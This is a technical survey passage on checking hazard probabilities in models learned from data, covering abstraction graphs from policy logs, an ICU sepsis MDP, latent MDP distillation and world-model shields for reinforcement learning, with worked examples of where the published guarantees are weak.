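All ten shifted environments got a confidence of 0%, so the test separated them perfectly from the unchanged one. But even the smallest offset tested made half the runs fail. Peper and colleagues left out smaller offsets because they could not tell whether those environments were outside the model. So the experiment does not show whether the test would detect a change that makes, say, 10% of runs fail.

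Using the median also weakens the guarantee. A theorem extends the safety bound to the new environment, with confidence equal to the confidence that the model fits every tile at once. A median of 78% means only that half of the tiles have a confidence of at least 78%. If new floodlights ruined the estimates in a third of the tiles, the median might hardly change, and those tiles could be the ones next to a barrier. The lowest confidence would be safer to use, but it could still be too high, because the chance that the model fits all tiles can be lower than the chance that it fits the worst one.

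A smaller α gives wider intervals, which are more likely to contain the behaviour of a new environment but also include worse cases for the model checker to find. In both experiments, lowering α reduced the guaranteed success probability and raised confidence in the fit. An analyst can make almost any environment fit by choosing a small enough α, but the resulting bound will be too weak to be useful.

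This test would also miss lasting glare. Peper and colleagues' model redraws the environment's influence at every step, and the validation compares only how often each estimate occurs in each tile. In the three-frame example, an environment with independent errors and one with glare in a quarter of the runs both have a 20% error rate at every position. With the same number of test images at each position, they would get the same score, although the hazard probability is 0.8% with independent errors and 6.9% with glare.

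## Models counted from recorded data: navigation, insulin dosing and sepsis care

The aircraft models combined measured camera errors with known equations of motion. No equation predicts how a patient in intensive care will respond to a drug, so an analyst checking a treatment policy has to estimate every transition from hospital records. Robotics engineers likewise estimate every transition from a policy's logs when they have no model of its surroundings.

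The analyst groups similar recorded states into abstract states, counts the moves between groups, labels some groups as hazards and runs a model checker on the result. If all the records come from the policy being checked, the counts give a Markov chain. To check a different policy, the analyst has to count the moves for each action separately, which gives an MDP and spreads the same records over many more rows of the transition table.

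### From a policy's logs to a graph

In *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) build a Markov chain from logs of a trained neural policy and check it with Storm. Each log entry contains a state, an action, the next state and any safety cost, such as one for a collision.

They group the states with CAPS (Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summarization), a method McCalmon, Le and colleagues designed in *CAPS* (2022) to explain policies to people. In a user study, people who saw its graphs interpreted trained agents correctly 80% of the time, against 10% with the next best method, but the study did not test whether the transition probabilities are right. Topin and Veloso had already summarised a policy as a Markov chain of abstract states in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement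 Learning*.

CAPS divides the recorded states with CLTree, a clustering method that uses yes-or-no tests on single variables to separate dense regions from sparse ones. Each cluster becomes a node with a readable description based on user-defined conditions. The edge probabilities are relative frequencies from the logs.

This kind of clustering groups states by where they lie, without regard to what happens next. One node in the published graph for a navigation task covers positions near the start or to the left of the danger area. If the policy behaves differently in those two places, the node's row is an average that fits neither, as in the aisle example.

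### Hazard labels from a learned estimate

In the earlier examples, a hazard was a fact about the state, such as a collision. Le and colleagues instead label nodes with a risk critic, a network trained on recorded transitions to estimate

Q(s,a) = E[ Σ γᵗ · c(sₜ,aₜ) ].

This is the expected sum of the safety costs c from now until the end of the run, where a cost t steps ahead is weighted by γᵗ. A node is unsafe if its estimate exceeds a threshold.

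Suppose a collision counts as 1 and ends the run, γ is 0.95 and the threshold is 0.5. If the next action from a node causes a collision with probability 0.6 and the other runs stay safe, the node gets an estimate of 0.6 and the label "unsafe". If every run from a node collides 20 steps later, the node gets an estimate of 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 and the label "safe".

With such labels, P(F≤H hazard) is the probability of reaching a node with a high risk estimate within H steps. This can be higher than the collision probability, because some runs leave such a node without colliding. It can also be lower, because a run can end in a collision from a node below the threshold.

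The critic adds its own errors. Le and colleagues define safety costs as nonnegative, so the expected sum cannot be negative. But in their published graphs, the start node has a risk estimate of −0.5, compared with 1.0 for the danger area. If these numbers are the critic's raw output, the estimate for the start is off by at least 0.5.

### What the missing step limit changes

To introduce PCTL, Le and colleagues give a bounded example, in which the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 100 steps must be at most 0.01. The formula they give for verification has no bound:

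P≥p [ ¬unsafe U goal ].

Here U means "until", so the formula requires that, with probability at least p, the agent reaches the goal without first entering an unsafe node, however long that takes.

Consider an agent that reaches the goal with probability 0.9% at each step, reaches a hazard with probability 0.1%, and otherwise carries on:

| | Within 100 steps | No limit |
|---|---|---|
| reaches the goal safely | 57.1% | 90% |
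| reaches the hazard | 6.3% | 10% |

Without a step limit, the agent meets a requirement to reach the goal safely in at least 85% of runs but fails a requirement to keep the hazard probability at or below 8%. With a limit of 100 steps, both results are reversed.

If a model passes the unbounded formula and its runs stop on reaching the goal, the hazard probability is at most 1 − p for every bounded horizon, because a run that enters an unsafe node before the goal cannot satisfy the formula. A failure implies much less about safety, because an agent that circles forever without touching anything also fails.

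The unbounded formula fits insulin dosing poorly. The task is to keep a patient's glucose in a safe range for 24 hours, with a measurement every 10 minutes, and it has no destination to reach. A query for staying safe over 144 steps would describe this task directly.

### What Storm found and what search found

Le and colleagues tested policies on three simulated tasks. In Maze and Navigation2, an agent must reach a goal without hitting walls or obstacles. In the third, the policy chooses insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes, whose glucose should stay between 65 and 105 mg/dL.

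Storm reported 5 to 11 violating paths per task on the CAPS graphs. With K-means, a common clustering method that assigns each state to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, the results were different:

| | Maze | Navigation2 | Dosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| violations with K-means | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| nodes that preserve the policy's action, CAPS | 51% | 83% | 37% |
| nodes that preserve the policy's action, K-means | 36% | 60% | 25% |

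An engineer using K-means would have passed the Maze and dosing policies. CAPS represents the policies better, but even its graph preserves the policy's action in only slightly more than a third of the nodes in the dosing task.

Le and colleagues then searched for violations in the simulators. Their program starts from the logged states with the highest estimated risk and runs the policy from there. If the log already covers a state well, the program shifts the state towards regions with less coverage. With a budget of 100 episodes, it reported 94 violations in Maze and 86 in Navigation2.

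They also added a shield, which hands control to a more cautious policy when the critic's estimate is too high. Storm found no violations in the shielded versions of these two tasks, but the search still reported 63 in Maze and 57 in Navigation2.

The search begins in the riskiest states it can find, and it records a violation when the critic's estimate exceeds a threshold, whether or not a collision follows. These counts are therefore not collision rates. The search also checks the estimate before the simulator takes a step, so a starting state can count as a violation before the policy acts. This may be why the search always found its first violation in its first episode.

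The search moves far from the critic's training data, where the critic is likely to be least reliable. With up to 20 shifts per state in the dosing task, the reported violations had an average Mahalanobis distance of 534 from the log. For a single variable, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. Le and colleagues treat large distances as a sign of novel failures, but some of these states may be impossible for any patient.

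A hundred ordinary episodes from the usual starting positions would have given the hazard probability itself to within 14 percentage points at 95% confidence, which would be enough to distinguish a shielded policy that usually collides from one that rarely does.

### Does a violation prove that the policy is unsafe?

Le and colleagues claim that a policy is certainly unsafe if Storm finds a violation and may still be unsafe if it finds none. The second claim is right, but the first does not hold when the graph has merged states.

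Suppose a delivery robot's log contains 100 runs. Fifty start in the west wing, cross a hall and reach the charger. The other fifty start in the east wing, cross the same hall and fall down the stairs. A learner that merges the hall into one node gives each exit a probability of 0.5. If the robot always starts in the west wing, the policy is safe, but the model gives it a 50% hazard probability. The model checker can produce a counterexample that leads from the west wing through the hall to the stairs. The two moves on this path each occur 50 times in the log, but no run contains both.

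Le and colleagues also define a counterexample too loosely, as a single path that enters an unsafe node. If p is 0.95, a path with a probability of 1% does not violate the formula on its own. The total probability of entering an unsafe node or never reaching the goal must exceed 5%, with all paths drawn from the same start distribution. Vinzent and colleagues' method for planning tasks adds up paths in this way and tests them against the real policy, whereas Le and colleagues declare the policy unsafe without replaying the path.

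A pass has some value as an estimate if the log contains many transitions out of every important node and the states merged into each node behave alike. It cannot rule out a hazard that is missing from the log.

Le and colleagues nevertheless need a complete graph for their PAC guarantee that the check and the search together miss an existing violation with probability at most δ. Their first assumption is that the graph over-approximates the reachable behaviour, so that every unsafe run either appears in it or begins in a node flagged as high-risk. No calculation on the same records can establish this, because two environments that differ only in an unrecorded move produce the same graph. The assumption, if true, would also reverse their two claims. When a model over-approximates, as MOSAIC's does, a pass can be trusted but a reported violation may not be real. A violation would be conclusive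 only if all the behaviour in the graph were real. A counted graph has neither property, since merging adds paths and sparse data removes them.

The bound also does not depend on how long the search runs, so a search of one episode has the same guarantee as a search of a million. The proof assumes that unfamiliar regions receive a high uncertainty score and that the search will therefore include them, but one episode could visit only a tiny part of those regions.

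### A patient model from hospital records

No simulator can settle such doubts for sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. In *ICU-Sepsis*, Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built an MDP of sepsis treatment from the records of about 17,000 patients in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care stays from 2001 to 2012. They intended the MDP as a benchmark for learning algorithms and warn against drawing medical conclusions from it.

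They divided each patient's record into four-hour blocks and described each block by 47 features, including age, vital signs and laboratory values. They then grouped the blocks with k-means, which gave a model with 716 states, including survival and death. Each of the 25 actions combines one of five doses of intravenous fluid with one of five doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The transition probabilities are again relative frequencies, one set for each action in each state.

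The records contain about 226,000 blocks for 17,900 combinations of state and action, an average of fewer than 13 per combination. Choudhary and colleagues therefore keep an action in a state only if it occurs there more than 20 times. If a policy chooses a discarded action, the model uses the average of the kept actions.

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) translated this MDP into PRISM's language and checked it with COOL-MC. Gross added an artificial first state that leads to the patient states with the same frequencies as the recorded admissions, so the results are averages over incoming patients. With this addition, the model has 717 states. The main labels are `survived` and `died`. Others are based on the features at the centre of each cluster, such as `high_sofa`, which marks the top quarter of states on the SOFA score, a measure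 of organ failure.

| Query | Best policy | Worst policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| patient survives | 87.5% | 63.3% | 87.5% |
| patient survives without entering a high-SOFA state | 46.7% | 29.9% | – |
| patient survives with no treatment at any point | – | – | 21.6% |
| policy gives maximum fluids without vasopressors at some point | – | – | 54.1% |

None of Gross's queries has a step limit. The trained policy matches the best possible survival rate. This is unsurprising because the network first imitated the optimal policy that Storm had computed, and during further training a shield replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one.

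Another query gives 44.3% as the lowest achievable probability of entering a high-SOFA state, counting patients who are already in one on admission. Gross interprets this as organ dysfunction that treatment cannot prevent. Because the figure includes those patients, it does not measure how many patients deteriorate despite the best treatment. To measure that, an analyst would have to restrict the start distribution to patients admitted with lower scores.

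### Why a step-bounded query would mislead here

A query for death within three days would be `P=? [ F<=19 "died" ]`, since three days are 18 blocks and the artificial first state uses one step. But the model classes patients by whether they were alive after 90 days, so the result would not be the probability of dying within three days. For example, a patient who leaves intensive care after two days and dies two months later moves to `died` right after the last recorded block.

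The model's episodes are also too short. Under the doctors' estimated policy, 78% of simulated patients survive, compared with 77% in the data, but the simulated episodes last 9.22 steps (37 hours) on average, while the recorded ones last 13.27 steps (53 hours). By the balancing argument for counted chains, a model that kept every count would reproduce both the survival rate and the average length, so something in the processing has shortened the episodes. Discarding rare treatments explains little of the difference, since lowering the threshold from 20 occurrences to 5 raises the average to only 9.8 steps. The agreement on survival therefore does not support using the model for bounded queries.

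### How sparse counts change the best and worst cases

The threshold has a much larger effect on the best policy. Choudhary and colleagues found a maximum survival rate of 88% with a threshold of 20 and 96% with a threshold of 5. They suspect that the best policy at a threshold of 5 exploits rare treatments that happened to be followed by good outcomes.

Such luck is common in small samples. If a treatment helps 80% of patients, six recorded uses will all succeed 26% of the time, but 21 will all succeed less than 1% of the time. A program that looks for the best of up to 25 actions in about 700 states will find many of these chance results. Raising the threshold reduces the problem but does not remove it. If 4 of 21 recorded uses led to a particular state, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for that transition is about 5% to 42%. Storm's 87.5% is exact for the estimated probabilities, but it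 does not account for this uncertainty.

The worst case is too mild for a different reason. Doctors rarely give treatments they expect to be dangerous, so the threshold removes most of these from the model. A policy that chooses a removed treatment gets the average result of the common treatments instead. Choudhary and colleagues found that a policy that picks doses at random has the same 78% survival rate as the doctors. Gross's minimum of 63.3% is therefore the worst result from combining treatments that doctors often used in each state. A policy that prescribed something worse could have a much lower survival rate in a hospital.

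### Treatments that doctors chose for unrecorded reasons

Even unlimited records would not make the treatment effects right if doctors based their choices on something that the model leaves out. Suppose that 2,000 patients share an abstract state. Half of them look much worse to an experienced doctor, perhaps because of the colour of their skin, but the record does not mention this. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the patients who look worse and to 20% of the others:

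| | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| patients who look worse | 240 of 800 (30%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| patients who look better | 10 of 200 (5%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| all patients, as recorded | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 160 of 1,000 (16%) |

The drug reduces the risk of death in both groups. The counted model contains only the last line, where the drug appears to raise the risk from 16% to 25% because doctors gave it mostly to sicker patients. A model checker used to find the safest policy would return one that gives nobody the drug, with a death probability of 16%. If a hospital followed this policy, 25% of the patients would die, compared with 17.5% if everyone received the drug.

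Exact model checking cannot correct this error, because the records and the arithmetic are already correct. Data from more patients would only narrow the confidence intervals around 25% and 16%. Comparing the model with the doctors' results would not reveal it either, because under their policy half the patients receive the drug and the model's death probability is 20.5%, exactly as in the records. Choudhary and colleagues' close match between 78% and 77% comes from this kind of comparison.

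Removing the bias requires adding the missing information to the state or using data from a trial that assigned treatments at random. An analyst who can do neither can assume a limit on how strongly the unrecorded factor affects treatment and death, then compute the range of results that limit allows. Logs of a neural policy avoid the problem if they contain every input the network received, because the network has no other information to base its choice on.

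Unrecorded judgement might also explain Gross's finding that the trained policy relies mainly on how much fluid the patient received in the previous four hours. This is the most important feature in 93.4% of states. Gross warns that such a policy could fail where past doses and the patient's condition are no longer correlated. In the hospital records, a large dose may show that a doctor considered the patient very ill, but this is no longer true once the policy sets the doses.

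### When fresh runs are the better choice

If the real system or a faithful simulator is available, the analyst can count hazards directly. In *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016) compared direct counting with checking a learned model, using standard PRISM models with known answers. They learned models with an existing algorithm, AALERGIA, and a genetic algorithm of their own. In each comparison, all methods had the same time limit, which ranged from 30 seconds to 30 minutes.

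AALERGIA arranges the recorded runs in a tree and merges two points if they have the same latest observation and their continuations are similar enough. The permitted difference is larger when fewer runs pass through the points. If the parameter that controls merging is 1, two points with ten runs each always pass the comparison, because the permitted difference exceeds 1, the largest difference possible. The algorithm therefore merges rarely visited states most readily, and these usually include the states near a rare hazard.

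Direct simulation was significantly more accurate for most systems. The learned models did well when the true system was small, such as a random chain with eight states, but could be very inaccurate when it was larger. In a protocol with a rare event, both approaches failed because no sampled run contained the event.

One of the failures was on a bounded query, the probability that computers running a leader election protocol elect a leader within L rounds. This probability rises in jumps as L increases. Simulation matched the true values, but the learned models produced a smooth curve and were far off for L = 3, 4 and 5. The aisle model has the same fault.

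Wang and colleagues found learning useful for systems that they could not restart many times, such as a water purification plant. Their models of three sensors, learned from one long recording, gave the next reading an average probability of at least 0.97. However, the readings change slowly, so this result does not show that the models would predict a rare failure.

For systems with many variables, learning took days unless they first simplified the recorded states, and they left the choice of simplification to future research. *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (2016) combines learning with refinement, which splits abstract states that are too coarse. Later researchers often used fresh runs to test a learned model, as Farooq and Iqbal did with their drones and Peper and colleagues did with their waypoint task. Neither study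 repeats the comparison at equal computing time, so Wang and colleagues' result remains a finding about two learning algorithms and a set of small benchmarks.

A counted model can still be more precise than direct counting when merging lets it reuse data. Suppose a hazard requires three slips in a row, each with probability 10%, so its probability is 0.1%. In 3,000 runs, about 300 have the first slip, 30 the second and 3 the third. Estimating the hazard's probability directly from those 3 cases gives a standard error of about 58% of the estimate. A model that treats the three slips as the same event can pool the data, 333 slips in 3,330 opportunities, which reduces the standard error to about 16%.

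This advantage disappears if the model estimates each of the three slips separately, because 300/3,000 × 30/300 × 3/30 is 3/3,000, the same as the direct count. If the third slip's probability is actually 30%, the true hazard probability is 0.3%. The pooled model then gives about 0.11%, while direct counting finds about nine hazards and is right on average.

A counted model therefore makes sense when fresh runs are impossible, too dangerous or too few to contain the hazard, and when independent evidence shows that the merged states behave alike. It can also be used to compare untried policies, provided that the records contain enough examples of their actions and the reasons for choosing them. Direct counting would have been simpler for Le and colleagues' navigation policies because the simulator was available, but for a new sepsis policy it would mean treating patients with that policy.

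## Neural world models: compressed state spaces and imagined runs

The methods in the previous section first clustered the recorded states, then counted transitions between clusters. A neural world model learns the grouping and the transition probabilities together. Its networks compress everything an agent has observed and done into an internal state, then predict the next internal state for any action the agent might take. Many such models also predict the reward, any safety violation and the end of the run.

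An imagined run is a sequence of states that the model generates without the real environment. Agents use these runs to plan ahead or to train. If the model has a fairly small number of internal states, a program can answer a hazard query exactly, as it would for any other MDP. If the internal state is a long list of numbers, the program can only sample imagined runs and count how many reach a hazard.

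Either way, the answer depends on what the internal state retains. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that two histories can lead to the same predicted reward but differ in something the agent needs to know to act safely. A model trained mainly to predict rewards may map both histories to the same internal state.

### Compressing a continuous task into a small MDP

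Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, take the first option. They start with a trained policy and an environment they can run but have no equations for. An encoder network turns each concrete state into a short string of bits, and each string is a state of a new MDP, the latent MDP. A second network gives the latent MDP's transition probabilities. A third, the distilled policy, imitates the original policy but takes only the bits as input.

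To make the bits informative, training also requires a decoder network to reconstruct the concrete state from them. Some bits copy the labels, such as "unsafe", instead of being learned, so a hazard never shares a latent state with a safe position. The latent MDPs used 9 to 16 bits, which gives 512 to 65,536 states.

The guarantees apply only to the distilled policy, so an engineer who wants to rely on them has to deploy that policy instead of the original network. In the tests, the distilled policy eventually earned about as much reward as the original, averaged over 30 episodes.

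Training can fail in a way that matters for hazard queries if the encoder gives almost every concrete state the same bits, as in the aisle example but on a larger scale. For CartPole, the pole-balancing task from an earlier section, training on uniformly sampled past transitions left only two latent states in use. Delgrange and colleagues reduced the problem by sampling transitions with rare latent states more often. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) instead used a training objective based on the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. This avoided the failure and distilled policies up to ten times faster.

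The 2023 method also corrects how the model predicts bits by making each prediction depend on the bits before it. Suppose a state leads to the goal with probability 1/2 and to each of two unsafe states with probability 1/4, and the first two bits stand for "goal" and "unsafe". A model that predicts every bit independently gets the frequency of each bit right, but it assigns probability 1/4 to states that are both goal and unsafe, which do not exist, and 3/16 to staying put, which never happens. With the 2023 correction, the model can represent these transition probabilities correctly.

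### What the measured losses guarantee

Two losses measure how well the latent MDP matches the environment. The reward loss is the difference between real and predicted rewards. The transition loss, L, is the total variation distance between the true and predicted distributions over the next latent state. Both are averages over the states that the distilled policy visits in the real environment.

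A single visit shows only one next state, not the true distribution over next states, so Delgrange and colleagues estimate an upper limit on L instead. They average, over all steps, 1 minus the probability that the latent model gave to the state that actually came next. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 33,400 steps are enough to bring this average within 0.01 of its true value at 99.5% confidence, provided that the samples are independent, which consecutive steps of one run usually are not.

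The estimate also counts real randomness as error. If a latent model has exactly the right probabilities for the first section's mobile robot in *near*, its loss in that state is zero, but the estimate would be 1 − (0.70² + 0.20² + 0.10²) = 0.46.

The guarantee concerns a discounted hazard value. This is the expected value of γᵀ, where T is the step at which a run first reaches a hazard and γ is a discount factor below 1, as in Le and colleagues' risk critic. Runs that never reach a hazard count as 0.

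Let E be the average difference between the true value and the latent model's value over the visited states. In a hazard both values are 1, so they agree. Elsewhere, each value is γ times the average value of the next state, and there are two sources of error. The latent model may have the wrong probabilities for the next state, which adds at most L on average because values lie between 0 and 1. The values of the next states may also be wrong, which adds E, since over a long run the next states are just visited states again. So E ≤ γ(L + E), which rearranges to

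E ≤ γL / (1 − γ).

For γ = 0.99, the bound is 99 times the transition loss. Delgrange and colleagues report the following losses and failure values for five standard tasks in 2023. The column with the bound follows from the formula:

| Task | Latent states | Transition loss (upper limit) | Bound on the average error | Discounted failure value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.400 | 39.6 | 3.2% |
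| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.382 | 37.8 | 0% |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.649 | 64.3 | 0.2% |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.131 | 13.0 | 7.0% |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.540 | 53.4 | 3.5% |

The failure values lie between 0 and 1, so their error cannot exceed 1 and none of these bounds constrains it. A bound of 5 percentage points on the average error would require a transition loss of about 0.0005. The 2021 paper found losses between 0.2 and 0.6 in most tests. It describes these numbers as limits on the difference in value, which leaves out the factor γ/(1 − γ) that appears in its theorem.

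The true losses may be much smaller, because the estimate includes randomness from both the environment and the compression. Delgrange and colleagues also compared the discounted reward from the starting state in the real environment and in the latent MDP. The difference was 0.04 in LunarLander and between 2.2 and 4.3 in the other tasks. If rewards lie between −0.5 and 0.5, as the theory assumes, discounted rewards range from −50 to 50, so these differences are fairly small. But two models with similar rewards can have different failure rates.

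An average over visited states can also hide a large error at the start. If an episode lasts 200 steps, only 1 in 200 visits is to a starting state, so an average error of 0.1 percentage points could still allow an error of 20 points at the start, where the analyst asks the query.

A model can have a small loss and still fail to separate dangerous states from safe ones. Suppose that one visited state in a thousand always leads to a hazard on the next step, and that the encoder merges this state with all the safe ones. The transition loss is only 0.002, but the merged row gives the hazard a probability of 0.1% even in the state where it is certain.

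### From a discounted value to a hazard within H steps

A safety requirement usually limits the hazard probability within H steps, not a discounted value. The discounted value still gives an upper limit on it. Write D for the expected γᵀ. Every run that reaches a hazard at step H or earlier contributes at least γᴴ to D, and no run contributes a negative amount. So D is at least γᴴ times the share of such runs, which gives

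P(F≤H hazard) ≤ D / γᴴ.

For γ = 0.99 and H = 100, the factor 1/γᴴ is 2.73. In the latent model, the probability of failure within 100 steps is therefore at most 8.7% for CartPole, which has a failure value of 3.2%, and at most 19.2% for LunarLander, which has a failure value of 7.0%.

The limit is exact only if every hazard happens at step H. Hazards that come earlier count for more than γᴴ, and hazards after step H add to D although the query ignores them. For the robot that starts in *clear*, D is 36.5% with γ = 0.99:

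| Horizon | Factor 1/γᴴ | Upper limit from D | True hazard probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.05 | 38.4% | 2.24% |
| 50 | 1.65 | 60.4% | 25.2% |
| 100 | 2.73 | 99.8% | 44.4% |
| 500 | 152 | over 100% | 94.8% |

At H = 5 the factor is almost 1, but the limit is 17 times the true probability because nearly all of D comes from later collisions. At long horizons the factor itself makes the limit loose, and the limit becomes useless once γᴴ falls below D. For CartPole, where D is 3.2%, this happens at 344 steps.

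An analyst can choose any discount for the query, regardless of the γ used to train the policy. A discount of 0.8 lowers the robot's limit at H = 5 from 38.4% to 5.4% and reduces the factor in the error bound from 99 to 4. The gain is smaller at long horizons. For H = 100, a discount of 0.996 gives a limit of 88.6%, still about twice the true 44.4%.

Acrobot shows how misleading a small discounted value can be. The task is to swing a two-part arm up to a target height, and failure means not reaching it. The discounted value is 0.2%, but the limit for the standard episode length of H = 500 steps is 33%. The latent model would fail in a third of its episodes if every failure occurred when time ran out, which is when a failure to reach a goal becomes certain.

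D can also give a lower limit on the probability of a hazard within H steps. Hazards after step H contribute at most γᴴ⁺¹ each, so if D is larger than γᴴ⁺¹, some hazards must happen within H steps. With γ = 0.99 and H = 100, D must be above 36%, so this limit is useful only for very dangerous policies.

The conversion is unnecessary if the analyst can run the ordinary backward recursion on the latent MDP, which takes H passes over a few thousand states. To relate the result to the real environment, the analyst can use the argument behind the error bound, which also works without a discount. Each step then adds at most L to the average error, so the total is at most H · L. This is the averaged form of the general error bound from the aisle section. The bound stays below 1 for up to seven steps with LunarLander's measured loss of 0.131, but for only one step with Acrobot's 0.649.

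### Checking the next few steps before every action

The second option samples imagined runs from the uncompressed model. While the agent operates, a program called a shield repeatedly samples runs from the agent's current state and uses them to decide whether to intervene. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) applies this idea to Atari games. Most earlier shields needed a known model of the dynamics that matter for safety. This one instead uses DreamerV3, a world model that learns from screen images, and labels that identify unsafe states.

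The agent has a task policy, trained to collect reward, and a backup policy, trained to avoid violations. Before each action, the program checks the condition

P≥1−Δ [ G≤H safe ],

which means that the hazard probability within H steps under the task policy must be at most Δ. It does so in three steps:

1. It samples m imagined runs of H steps from the current internal state, with the task policy choosing the actions.
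2. It computes the fraction of runs without a violation.
3. If the fraction is at least 1 − Δ + ε, the task policy's action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup policy chooses the action.

The margin ε allows for errors in the estimate. This query always starts from the agent's current state rather than from a distribution over start states, so averaging over safer states cannot hide the danger of the current one.

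However, limiting the risk at every check does not limit the risk of a whole episode to the same level. An agent with a constant 0.7% chance of reaching a hazard at each step has a 10% chance of reaching one within 15 steps. With Δ = 0.1, H = 15 and exact estimates (so that no margin is needed), this agent would pass every check, but its chance of reaching a hazard within 1,000 steps would be 99.9%. A designer who wants a whole episode to be safe has to account for the number of checks when setting Δ.

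A failed check gives no assurance by itself, because safety then depends on the backup policy. Goodall and Belardinelli say that the agent stays safe if the backup policy has finished learning, but even a perfect backup policy cannot avoid a hazard that is already inevitable.

In the Atari tests, the shield led to significantly fewer violations during training than other safety-aware methods did, and in some games the agent also earned more reward. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) extends the method to Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with continuous movements, again with images as input. The paper reports far fewer violations than with other safety-aware algorithms, with good rewards.

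The two policies also conflicted in the robot tasks. If the shortest route to a goal crosses an unsafe area, the task policy heads into it, the backup policy brakes, the check passes again and the task policy heads back in. Goodall and Belardinelli think this cycle caused the highly variable rewards in their first attempts. They solved the problem by penalizing violations when training the task policy, and they consider such a penalty crucial for stable learning.

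The violation counts are good evidence that the shield helps. They do not show that the true hazard probability was below Δ whenever a check passed, because a shield with badly wrong estimates can still prevent many accidents.

### How accurate the learned model must be

If the program could sample from the real environment, it would need 185 runs for an error of at most ε = 0.1 at 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality. For samples from a learned model, Goodall and Belardinelli require 738 runs, about four times as many. The extra runs halve the sampling error, which leaves the other half of ε for errors in the model. A modern graphics processor can draw several hundred short imagined runs at once.

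The accuracy requirement is much harder to meet. The theorem requires the learned next-state probabilities in every state to be within a total variation distance of ε/H of the true ones. For ε = 0.1, this is 0.0067 at H = 15 and 0.001 at H = 100. Under the usual definition of this distance, a total error of ε/2 would allow only ε/(2H), so the requirement may have to be twice as strict.

For models with a table of states, Goodall and Belardinelli calculate how much data is enough. With 512 states, two actions and a distance of 0.0067, their formula gives about 63 billion samples of each action in each state. This estimate is very conservative. The standard inequality that Starre and colleagues quote gives about 4 million, or roughly 4 billion for the whole table. Both estimates grow with the square of the horizon, so a horizon ten times as long requires a hundred times the data.

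DreamerV3 has no such table. For continuous states, the 2024 paper uses Pinsker's inequality to bound total variation distance using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. To guarantee a distance of at most 0.0067, the divergence must be below 0.00009. DreamerV3's training reduces a related divergence, but its standard settings do not penalize values below 1, so a low training loss is not evidence that the model is accurate enough.

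The check also depends on how the program recognises a violation in an imagined run. A network predicts a cost for each step, which should be C for a violation and 0 otherwise, and the program sums the discounted costs. A violation at step H or earlier adds at least γᴴ⁻¹ · C, so a run with a lower total counts as safe. This is the same reasoning as in D/γᴴ, but here it is exact because the program applies it to each run separately before averaging. It assumes that the predicted costs are close to 0 or C. With γ = 0.99 and H = 15, the threshold is 0.87 · C, so a run whose only nonzero predicted cost is 0.8 · C would pass.

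### Too short to avoid the hazard or too long to predict it

A check over H steps is useful only if the agent can still avoid a hazard once that hazard is within H steps. Goodall and Belardinelli illustrate this with a robot that looks two steps ahead. It can avoid a vat of acid directly in its path, but it steps onto a conveyor belt that leads to another vat because that vat is more than two steps away. Nothing can then stop the belt from carrying the robot into the acid.

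Suppose a car approaches a wall at 20 metres a second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and makes ten decisions a second. It needs 40 metres to stop. With H = 15, the imagined runs cover 1.5 seconds, or 30 metres, so the check first fails when the wall is at most 30 metres away. Even with full braking from that moment, the car hits the wall at 10 metres a second or more. The check needs a horizon of at least 21 steps to detect the wall one step before braking becomes too late.

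Longer horizons make model errors more harmful. If the learned probabilities are within 0.005 of the true ones in every state, the hazard probability can be wrong by up to 5 percentage points at H = 11 and 10 points at H = 21. With Δ = 0.1, an error of 10 points uses up the whole allowance, and the shield would have to intervene whenever any imagined run failed. An engineer can improve the model or reduce how far ahead the car must look. At 10 metres a second, for example, the stopping distance is 10 metres, and 11 steps are enough.

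Earlier methods used different horizons. Bounded Prescience Shielding runs the Atari simulator itself, so it has no model error, but in the worst case it has to try every sequence of actions. It looks five steps ahead, which already gives 1.9 million sequences with 18 possible actions. Latent shielding looks 15 steps ahead by sampling runs from a world model, which takes less computation.

Goodall and Belardinelli aim to look further ahead without lengthening the imagined runs. They stop each run early and use a safety critic, similar to Le and colleagues' risk critic, to estimate the discounted cost beyond that point. This avoids accumulating the world model's errors over many steps but introduces the critic's errors instead.

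The critic also returns an average, which is poorly suited to a test that sorts runs into safe and unsafe. Suppose each imagined run lasts 15 steps and the critic covers the next 15, with γ = 0.99 and a threshold of 0.99²⁹ · C, or about 0.75 · C. If a run ends in a state with a 50% chance of an immediate violation that ends the episode, and no risk after that, a perfect critic returns 0.5 · C. After discounting, this adds 0.43 · C, and the run counts as safe. If all the imagined runs end in such states, the program estimates a hazard probability of 0 when the true one is 50%. Drawing a random outcome from the critic's estimate for each run, instead of adding the average, would reduce this error.

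### Can anyone measure the accuracy where there is no data?

The theorem for imagined runs requires the model to be accurate in every state. Goodall and Belardinelli call this a strong assumption and suggest that accuracy in the states relevant to safety may be enough. But data for those states is the hardest to get, because the shielded agent collects the training data, and the better the shield works, the less often the agent comes near a hazard. The imagined runs, however, follow the unshielded task policy into those states.

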